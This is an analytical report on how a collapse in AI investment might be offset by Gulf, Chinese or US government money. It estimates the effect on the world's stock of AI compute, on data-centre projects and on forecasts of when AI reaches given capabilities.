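Gulf states can invest without approval from the US Congress. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, owns shares in OpenAI, and Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic. In October 2025 a group that included MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. Most of the money in such a deal goes to the previous owners and existing lenders, so the purchase itself adds very little capacity. The Emirati company G42 is adding capacity directly by building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use.

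Gulf state funds own roughly $5 trillion of assets. If they moved 2 percent of that into AI each year, they would supply $100 billion, nearly half of the $220 billion gap. They could easily keep one laboratory running. But they would be least willing to sell other assets after a fall in share prices, and much of their money is already in American shares. The war with Iran also makes them less reliable, because it disrupted Gulf oil exports and governments may want to keep the money at home.

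China's government plays a larger part in its AI industry. Bank of America estimated that the government would supply about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of the country's AI investment in 2025, more than half the total. China's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) to invest over many years. Some local governments also subsidise electricity and computing for AI companies.

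This money could keep Chinese laboratories going through an American market crash, but it would not pay for OpenAI's data centres. It also can't buy chips that China can't make or import, and the new American rules on renting chips in Southeast Asia have further restricted China's access to them.

### What the Federal Reserve did in 2020

Central banks can act on the largest scale. In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down the economy, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds. It later set a limit of $750 billion, about as much as the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. The Fed bought only about $14 billion, including bonds of ExxonMobil and other energy companies.

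Most of the effect came from the Federal Reserve's promise, because investors became willing to lend once they knew it would buy bonds if they didn't. The credit spread on investment-grade bonds fell from about 4 percentage points in late March to less than 2 by early June, and companies sold record amounts of new debt.

Under the same rules, Oracle's bonds would qualify, even if rating agencies downgraded the company three more steps. CoreWeave's ordinary bonds would not, because they were never investment grade. The Federal Reserve also can't design a programme for one failing company. Since 2010, American law has required its emergency lending programmes to be open to a broad group of borrowers and approved by the Treasury secretary.

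Cheaper credit did not restore investment in shale, because demand for fuel had collapsed and shareholders wanted cash. A similar programme for AI would help most if companies still had plenty of customers but lenders had panicked, and much less if companies no longer expected new data centres to make money.

The Federal Reserve had no reason to start such a programme in autumn 2026, when credit spreads were still low.

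### Would Washington attempt a rescue?

The best evidence that governments might fill the gap comes from Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of affairs, including one with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Trump pressed the board to take him back, and it reinstated him on 23 November. The S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent that day. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump worried about both falling share prices and a Chinese company hiring Huang. His allies had argued that Huang was "too big to fail" (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, *Too big to fail*, 2026).

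Casiano and Sorace (2026) report in *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang* that Trump claimed to have prevented a market collapse. The claim is doubtful because AI shares had begun to fall weeks before Huang resigned and fell again in early December. Still, the episode shows that this president will intervene quickly when AI shares drop. Osmonbekov adds that Trump assured Nvidia's board that his administration would not punish the company for possible breaches of export or securities law if it rehired Huang. None of this cost public money, so it is weaker evidence that he would or could spend $200 billion.

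People who expect a rescue usually point to rivalry with China. If American laboratories lost their funding while China's government kept funding its own, Chinese laboratories might catch up, and no president would want to be blamed for that. This is a strong argument for keeping some leading American laboratories and chip makers in business, but a much weaker one for saving all of them. Google DeepMind would still have Alphabet's money, and another company could buy a failed laboratory's models and hire its researchers. Sacks made much the same point in 2025.

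Public opinion weighs against a bailout. Voters had just backed restrictions on data centres, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Sanders responded to Huang's return by saying that the owners of big technology companies, not taxpayers, must rescue failing AI companies (Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026)). The campaign group RDP wants Democrats to refuse AI companies public money under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026)). Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that refusing could win the party a lasting majority. Both work with RDP, so these appeals are evidence of an organised campaign more than of wide agreement. But Trump's intervention at Nvidia drew criticism from Republicans too.

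A hostile Congress can block new guarantees, grants and tax credits. It has much less control over loans that the Energy Department can already make, or over the Federal Reserve. Some help is also easier to pass because it doesn't look like a rescue. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) makes that complaint about a bill with bipartisan support.

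Opposition to a bailout can also collapse during a market panic. In September 2008 the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

### Saving the banks or saving the buildout

After 2000, the US government let telecom carriers go bankrupt. Their networks kept running under new owners, and the losses did not bring down the banking system, so officials had little reason to save the companies. Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* that technology companies are not like banks and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. A bank's failure can freeze payments and frighten depositors at other banks, whereas OpenAI's customers could switch to a rival.

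The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, which makes this less reassuring. But a government can protect banks without protecting the companies that borrowed from them. Suppose Millbrook's tenant leaves, Millbrook defaults and its bank loses $13.8 million. If the government gives the bank that much new capital, depositors are safe and someone else buys Millbrook's chips. But nobody has ordered new chips, and the bank will probably be more careful about its next AI loan.

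Covering bank losses would also cost less than sustaining the buildout. If the largest banks lost 10 percent of their AI exposure, replacing the money would cost about $100 billion once. Keeping the buildout on plan would cost about $220 billion every year, and more if the plans kept growing. A government facing angry voters is much more likely to cover the banks' losses than to fund the buildout.

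If OpenAI ran out of money, officials might help arrange a sale to a richer company, as they did with failing banks in 2008. Its users might notice little change, but a buyer that acquired OpenAI through bankruptcy could reject many of its computing contracts, in which case some of the data centres planned for it would never open.

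## How much compute a spending cut would remove

Governments would probably replace only part of the missing money, so a long downturn could reduce AI spending sharply, but it would affect the amount of compute much less. If companies halved their spending on AI chips in 2027 and kept it at that level, the world's stock of compute would still more than double by the end of 2029. Their existing chips would keep running, and each dollar would buy more compute every year.

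### The stock equation

The change in compute from one year to the next depends on how many chips companies retire and how much new compute their money buys:

**next year's compute = this year's compute × (1 − share retired) + chip spending × compute per dollar**

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

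Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total of a year earlier, so they bought about 13 million that year (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, companies will buy about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million.

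Chips have historically delivered about 30 percent more compute per dollar each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate in data on 500 systems built since 2019. Performance doubled every nine months and hardware cost doubled every year, which implies that compute per dollar grew about 26 percent a year. The 30 percent figure also fits 2026 fairly well. The four big hyperscalers spent 84 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier. At 30 percent more compute per dollar, that spending would buy 2.4 times as much compute (1.84 × 1.3), close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales.

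Epoch AI's totals don't account for retired chips, because the stock has grown so quickly that old chips have little effect on the total. Chips sold before 2024 make up only about 3 percent of the 53 million. Assuming that 5 percent of the stock is retired each year is therefore cautious, at least for the first few years.

### Three cases

Suppose spending halves in 2027. The 2026 budget bought 33 million H100-equivalents, and the same money would buy 42.9 million a year later, so half of it would buy 21.5 million. Adding that to the 50.4 million still running gives 71.8 million, 35 percent more than at the end of 2026. The table continues the calculation for three years and compares it with flat spending and with 40 percent annual growth, the rate Bloomberg Intelligence expects for 2027 alone.

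| Chip spending from 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 40% a year | 53 million | 110 million | 214 million | 402 million | 7.6-fold |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 53 million | 93 million | 144 million | 210 million | 4.0-fold |
| Halves and stays there | 53 million | 72 million | 96 million | 128 million | 2.4-fold |

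Halving spending would leave the world with about a third of the compute it would have had in 2029 if spending had kept growing, though the total stock of compute would never shrink. If spending stayed flat, compute at the end of 2029 would be at about the level it would have reached a year earlier with growing spending. If spending halved, the delay would be about 21 months.

Even if spending keeps growing, growth in the stock of compute would slow from about 2.6-fold in 2026 to roughly twofold in 2027. To keep chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would have to raise their spending by about 92 percent every year, which they could hardly do for long.

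If the four hyperscalers had lost all outside money in autumn 2026, they would have had to cut spending by about 22 percent. If every buyer in the world made a cut of that size, the world's stock of compute would still grow by 58 percent in 2027. Spending would have to fall by about 94 percent for the stock to shrink that year.

The results depend more on compute per dollar than on the starting values. Epoch AI's chip counts could be too high or too low by about half, but if all years are wrong by the same proportion, the growth rates stay the same. If expensive memory stopped compute per dollar from improving, the stock would grow by only 75 percent in three years with spending halved. If chip prices instead fell by a lasting 25 percent on top of the usual improvement, the stock with spending halved would reach about 155 million by the end of 2029 instead of 128 million.

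H100-equivalents understate how much newer chips help with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold. If companies retired few chips that year, new compute equal to 1.6 times the old stock added 3.6 times the old capacity, so each new H100-equivalent did about 2.25 times as much agent work as an old one. If chips bought in 2027 had the same advantage over the existing stock, the capacity to run agents would grow by about 86 percent that year even with halved spending. The advantage may not be that large again, but if it were, halving spending would be less severe for companies that mainly run agents than growth in H100-equivalents indicates.

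### From order to operation

The table counts chips when companies buy them, which is before they are installed and running. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. The total delay can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before the cloud company receives them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two quarters.

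By the same reasoning, 11 million to 20 million will be waiting at the end of 2026. If all chip sales stopped then, the compute in operation would still rise by about 27 percent if the delay is one quarter, or about 60 percent if it is two. Someone looking only at running data centres could miss the start of a crash for several months.

Loans agreed in advance delay the effect further. The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's Google chips pays out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as the equipment arrives, and around $24 billion of it is due to be paid out by summer 2027 (Epoch AI, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). The lenders have already committed this money, so a rise in interest rates would not by itself stop the deliveries.

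Data centres take longer to build than chips, and many are due to open soon. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction. More than 24 gigawatts of that, at 40 campuses, should open in 2027, and most of these sites are over half finished. In 2026, tenants have also signed just under $1 trillion of leases that they can't cancel. The three analysts expect about 50 gigawatts to open in 2027. Brad Gerstner, the investor who wrote to Meta in 2022, expects only about 25, roughly what those 40 campuses alone would provide.

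However, a finished building provides no compute until its equipment is installed. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. If equipment makes up 80 percent of that, filling 24 gigawatts would cost up to $960 billion, and companies have not yet paid for much of it. In a sharp downturn, owners or tenants could cut their chip orders, leaving many new buildings partly empty when they open.

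At first, other buyers might take the chips from cancelled orders. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes the supply of fast memory as the main limit on chip production. While other buyers are waiting, a cancelled order changes who receives a chip but not how many chips factories make. Spending cuts would start to reduce the world's compute only once no buyers were waiting.

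### How long AI chips stay useful

If chips wore out quickly, a spending cut would be much more damaging, because companies would need most of their smaller budgets to replace old chips. Hyperscalers once wrote off their servers over four years, then lengthened this to five or six. But Dubach (2026) reports in *AI Capex Arms Race* that Amazon took a $920 million charge in late 2024 to retire some equipment early, then shortened the accounting life of some servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development.

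Critics think the real figure is even shorter. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, estimates that hyperscalers will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Dubach doubts that anyone can be sure of the amount but agrees with Burry that they will understate it, since Nvidia now releases a new chip design every year instead of every two years.

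This dispute is mostly about profit. If Burry is right, the companies are earning less than they report, and investors may become less willing to fund them. But a chip that has lost its value in the accounts can still run a model, and operating it costs little. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and Epoch AI puts a data centre's total power use at roughly twice the rating of its chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each H100 costs about 11 cents an hour, while H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. Owners also pay for staff, space and repairs, but rents could fall a long way before they switched the chips off.

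When a site has no spare electricity, owners sometimes retire working chips because newer ones get more compute from the same supply. That makes sense in a boom, when new chips are arriving quickly. In a downturn, fewer new chips would need the power, so owners would probably keep old ones in use longer.

The market for older chips in 2026 supports the longer estimates. According to Pilz and colleagues, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI and contained about $7 billion of hardware. About a year later, Anthropic agreed to rent that whole site and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Customers were also renewing their H100 contracts at the original rates. But compute was scarce at the time, and the H100 has been widely available only since 2023, so nobody has seen how it sells in its sixth year or during a long surplus.

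To test the critics' view, suppose every chip stops working after three years. With halved spending, the stock would still grow by about two thirds between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029. Nearly all of that growth would come in the first two years, and the stock would grow by only about 4 percent in 2029 because the huge number of chips bought in 2026 would all stop working. If compute per dollar had also stopped improving, the stock would be slightly smaller at the end of 2029 than at the end of 2026. This combination is unlikely, but it is the most plausible way for a halving of spending to shrink the world's compute.

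Unused chips lose their value much faster than unused optical fibre. The cables from the telecom boom lasted for decades and gained capacity as optics improved, but a chip can't improve in this way. If compute per dollar rises by 30 percent a year, compute that costs $100 today will cost $27 in five years and $7 in ten. Chips left idle until 2036 would be almost worthless, so later companies would not benefit from them the way Google and YouTube benefited from the telecom carriers' spare fibre. Later companies could benefit from the buildings and power connections, but these account for only about a fifth of a data centre's cost.

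### Who would get the compute

AI laboratories could still gain compute during a downturn by taking over some of the chips that others use. The five leading laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)), out of the 12 million to 16 million then running. The rest ran other companies' models, image generators, systems that choose advertisements, and many other workloads.

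OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the total. If they had 20 percent at the end of 2026 and doubled their share to 40 percent by the end of 2029, while the industry's spending halved, their compute would grow almost fivefold, from 10.6 million to about 51 million H100-equivalents. If their share didn't change, it would grow only 2.4-fold. A laboratory that can afford to expand could therefore still add compute quickly while the industry cuts spending, but other users would have a smaller share.

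Compute has already moved this way without a crash. The site that Anthropic rented from Musk's company, by then part of SpaceX, holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceX's own laboratory used at the end of 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was so short of capacity that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. In a similar shortage, Anthropic could immediately use much of a failed rival's compute. If demand had fallen too, it would need fewer extra chips to serve customers but could use cheap ones for research.

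A lab short of money would probably cut some of its research compute and keep serving customers. Estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast put the cost of compute at about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, and the newest models' revenue well above that. Switching those models off would therefore worsen the shortage, whereas training runs and experiments bring in no money until later. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. Halving its research compute would have freed about 435,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole site that Anthropic rented, but OpenAI would still have owed the rent on them.

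Bankruptcy would move compute to new owners at lower prices. Suppose Millbrook Compute fails two years after buying $100 million of chips that last six years. A buyer could spend $100 million on new chips, which would provide 1.69 times as much compute for six years, or as much as Millbrook's chips would provide in 10.1 years. Millbrook's chips have only four years left, so they are worth at most about $39 million to that buyer. A lender might accept $30 million for them in a weak market, which is about a quarter less than the same total compute would cost from new chips. This comparison ignores the newer chips' lower electricity use, which would offset part of the saving.

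If an AI company defaulted, the companies that guaranteed its debts would often have first choice of what to do with the chips and buildings. If Anthropic defaulted on the lease for its Google chips, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold. At Lake Mariner, a data centre site in Anthropic's expansion, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the building's lease if the tenant, a cloud company called Fluidstack, stops paying. Google might end up with space built for Anthropic, a rival of its own laboratory. A crash could easily increase the richest companies' share of the world's compute.

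### Sites that never open

A data centre that already has chips and power is likely to find a new operator, because most of its cost has already been paid. The buyer of an unfinished one must decide whether completing it is worth the remaining cost, compared with buying or renting a working data centre cheaply.

If a tenth of the 60 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction never opened, the world would lose space and power for at least 5.5 million H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of the stock at the end of 2026. This estimate uses OpenAI's ratio at the end of 2025, about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Newer chips do more with the same power, so the loss would be larger. Some of the chips meant for those sites could go to other data centres, but only if those centres had room.

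Sites with a large power connection and permits would be the most likely to survive, since another developer might need years to obtain both. Work would stop first at sites that still lacked power or had lost their tenant. Larger projects may also be more exposed, because Epoch AI expects the time between starting a project and using it to lengthen as compute grows, and a longer project is more likely to run into a credit squeeze.

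Epoch AI was more optimistic in August 2026, concluding that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, because lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion when the company was still small. Developers of five sites, including Lake Mariner, had raised about $15.2 billion of that before they started building, which makes those sites much less likely to stop halfway. But Epoch reached its conclusion before AI borrowing slumped in September, and developers that haven't yet raised money can't rely on the same terms.

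Even sites that already have loans are vulnerable during construction. At Lake Mariner, Google's guarantee starts only when Fluidstack's lease does. Until then, the lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, which has promised to pay the full cost of finishing the buildings. If TeraWulf ran out of money before the lease started, the lenders would have a claim on an unfinished data centre, with no rent coming in and no guarantee from Google.

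## What a funding shortfall would do to AI timelines

If companies halved their spending on AI chips in 2027, the world's compute would grow by about a third that year instead of doubling. That would lengthen AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach stated levels of capability, but researchers disagree about how much. They mainly dispute whether laboratories could keep improving algorithms, the methods for training and running models, just as quickly with fewer chips. If laboratories could, a long shortfall might delay AI by about a year; otherwise, the delay could be several years.

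### From fewer chips to weaker models

Models usually get better when laboratories train them with more compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Our World in Data estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, the highest estimate so far.

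A laboratory that ran short of money could still make its training runs larger for a while. Suppose Larkfield AI, the hypothetical laboratory, uses 10 percent of its research compute for its main training run and 90 percent for experiments. It could raise the training run's share to 40 percent and train its next model with four times as much compute without buying more chips, but it would have a third less compute for experiments.

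Researchers need experiments to improve their algorithms. They train small models with and without a new idea, then try the most promising ideas on larger ones. With fewer chips, they test fewer ideas, or test them on models too small to show whether an idea works at full size.

AI laboratories also use compute to earn the revenue that pays for next year's compute. A laboratory with too few chips has to turn customers away or limit their usage, and a disappointing new model attracts fewer customers. The laboratory's revenue then grows more slowly, so it can afford fewer chips. The effect would be delayed, because chips that companies had already ordered would keep arriving for months.

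### A forecast based on the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. If a model succeeds at half the tasks that take an expert two hours, its 50 percent time horizon is two hours. Its 80 percent time horizon is shorter, because models are more reliable on short tasks. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50 percent time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

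In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, a laboratory can train an equally good model with a third of the compute.

They also assume that laboratories improve efficiency by running experiments, and that further improvements become harder to find:

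**growth rate of efficiency is proportional to (experiment compute)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β**

Here λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Efficiency grows at a constant rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means efficiency has to grow at λ ÷ β times the rate of experiment compute. One estimate for OpenAI puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95, so when compute doubles, efficiency nearly doubles too. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would improve more and more slowly.

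Finally, they assume that compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate. This gives:

**growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute**

The exponent of 0.454 means that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. These rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth.

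Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. After the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each model was trained, a single slope explained about 95 percent of the remaining variation in time horizons. But two families are not much evidence, and before the adjustment the largest models fell somewhat below the line.

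The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, models would complete one-month tasks half of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80 percent reliability on such tasks seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them must happen after 2028.

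The delays could be longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in AI reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Growth in the number of human researchers makes less difference. If it continues while the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

In this model, a milestone arrives when compute reaches a certain level, so any delay to compute delays the milestone equally. If chip spending halved in 2027 and stayed there, the world would not reach the compute otherwise expected at the end of 2029 until early 2034. A laboratory whose compute grew at the same rate as the world's would reach the corresponding time horizon about four years late. The 21-month delay calculated earlier is shorter because it measures how far behind compute would be at the end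 of 2029, and the gap would keep growing after that.

The forecast leaves out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve the algorithms, the better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at research, and progress speeds up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this scenario by assuming that experiment compute limits research and labour does not. They say their forecast would stop applying if it began.

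### How the forecast has done so far

Progress in 2026 was much faster than the forecast. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported in April that time horizons were doubling every three to four months, or growing 8- to 16-fold a year. Doubling every seven months means growing only about 3.3-fold a year. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so their model could explain the new pace only if compute had also started growing 8- to 16-fold a year. That is well above the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI finds in training compute.

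Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is roughly five doublings longer. At three to four months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon during 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. The slowdown would then not delay that milestone, although it could still delay harder ones.

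Time horizons have also become harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Testing a model on one-month tasks requires many such tasks and experts willing to spend a month on each.

None of this tests the forecast's central claim, because laboratories did not have to cut their compute in 2026. The evidence does show that a new training method can greatly speed up progress by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in three of four measures of capability. The trend was two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference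 came from reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and rewards success.

The speed-up may have been a single jump. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous blogger, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold once, at different times, when they started large-scale training of reasoning models. If so, compute could matter more again once laboratories have used up the easy gains from this method.

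### How much progress comes from algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the best evidence that AI could keep improving without much more compute. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 100 septillion calculations each, less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

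Outside estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate Ho and other co-authors found in 2024. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher range. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 on small models. It found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year combined.

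| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | about 1.9-fold | small models using public methods and data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3-fold | the first stage of training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold (plausible range 1.9 to 37) | task length |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6-fold | scores on many benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | compute needed to match existing models, 2023–2025 |

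MIRI's estimate is so high partly because it measures how cheaply a developer can match an existing model, which is much easier than building a better one. The sixfold estimate is more relevant to how fast the frontier advances.

More evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A lower pretraining loss means better predictions. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the usual relationship between compute and loss, the decline should have slowed.

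The sudden change may be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years beforehand. In March 2026 it finished a model that its president described as the product of two years of research. The company could therefore have applied a backlog of ideas and unused compute all at once. General measures of capability also don't show the same sudden change. To explain the difference, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

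### Why better algorithms still need compute

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his account of algorithms, because a laboratory uses only a small part of its compute for the final training run. At October 2026 rental prices, a run of 100 septillion calculations on H100 chips would cost about $190 million if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, which is about 3 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic used much of the rest to serve customers, but its researchers also needed compute for the experiments that made such a small run possible.

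Some algorithms also work well only with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it reconstructs to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Without larger training runs, laboratories would have gained much less from either change.

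Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that growth in compute inflates measured gains from algorithms less for recent progress, because laboratories probably compare each new model with one from only a year or so earlier. In his invented example, a laboratory's 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods at the larger 2026 compute scale, and 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale. If these numbers are roughly realistic, a laboratory with no extra compute would lose only some of the benefit of new algorithms. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real figures.

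Anthropic provides a more direct test. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in the company's research. METR's researchers had unusually deep access to the company, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Tadepalli objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that faster researchers also need more compute to test their ideas. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

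Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute halved and labour stayed the same, progress would slow by 27 percent. But AI agents do a growing share of the labour, and they also run on chips. If total labour, human and AI, also halved, progress would slow by 50 percent.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a simple extrapolation in which this acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. If that happened, a funding shortfall that began to reduce compute in 2028 would come too late to affect it. But Tadepalli's objection is a good reason to doubt that the acceleration could keep compounding without many more chips.

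### The same cut with and without slower algorithms

Suppose Larkfield's compute normally grows fourfold a year, its algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and its best model has a time horizon of one week. A funding shortfall then reduces its compute growth to twofold a year. In one case, its researchers keep improving algorithms as quickly as before. In the other, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. The table uses their figure of 0.454 to convert compute and efficiency into a time horizon. The delay is the extra time Larkfield needs to reach the time horizon it would otherwise have reached after three years.

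| | Compute, yearly growth | Efficiency, yearly growth | Time horizon after three years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortfall | 4-fold | 3-fold | 30 weeks | none |
| Shortfall, algorithms unaffected | 2-fold | 3-fold | 11 weeks | 14 months |
| Shortfall, algorithms slow down too | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 5 weeks | 3 years |

The same cut causes more than twice the delay if algorithms depend on compute. In both cases, Larkfield's models keep improving throughout the shortfall.

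A brief shortfall would do much less damage. If its funding recovered after one year, Larkfield would be about three months behind in the first case and six months in the second. It might then catch up partly by using ideas that its researchers had tested during the shortfall but couldn't afford to use in training a large model, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in 2026.

The truth is probably between the two cases. Researchers can improve some algorithms with little compute, and a laboratory would protect its most useful experiments first. But a long shortfall should be closer to the second case, because researchers would eventually run out of ideas they could test with little compute.

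### How other forecasts treat investment

Forecasters usually treat AI investment as an input to their models, so they don't predict whether investors will supply the money. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines algorithmic progress, investment and hardware efficiency to estimate when AI will have effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A user who expects a crash can enter slower investment growth and get a later date. To represent the crash's full effect, the user would also have to lower algorithmic progress by hand.

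In Epoch AI's best-known slowdown case, growth slows even when companies have the money, because larger projects take longer to build. A laboratory can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately, but Epoch AI estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years and that a new advanced chip factory, at an investment of around $300 billion, takes four to five. Long construction times would also slow the recovery from a shortfall. If companies cancelled factories in 2027 and changed their minds in 2029, the new chips might not arrive until 2033 or later.

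The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, models compute for experiments, for AI researchers and for training separately. In one version of its model, cutting a laboratory's compute for all three to a tenth, and keeping it there, makes progress about six times slower than if compute stayed at its original level, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. Progress slows less than tenfold because the laboratory can still use its existing models for research and because research effort falls by less than compute.

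A market downturn is unlikely to cut a leading laboratory's compute by 90%. If a smaller cut followed the same pattern, halving compute would slow progress by a factor of about 1.7. Both figures are relative to a baseline in which compute stays constant. Laboratories plan for rapid growth, so they would fall further behind their plans than these figures suggest.

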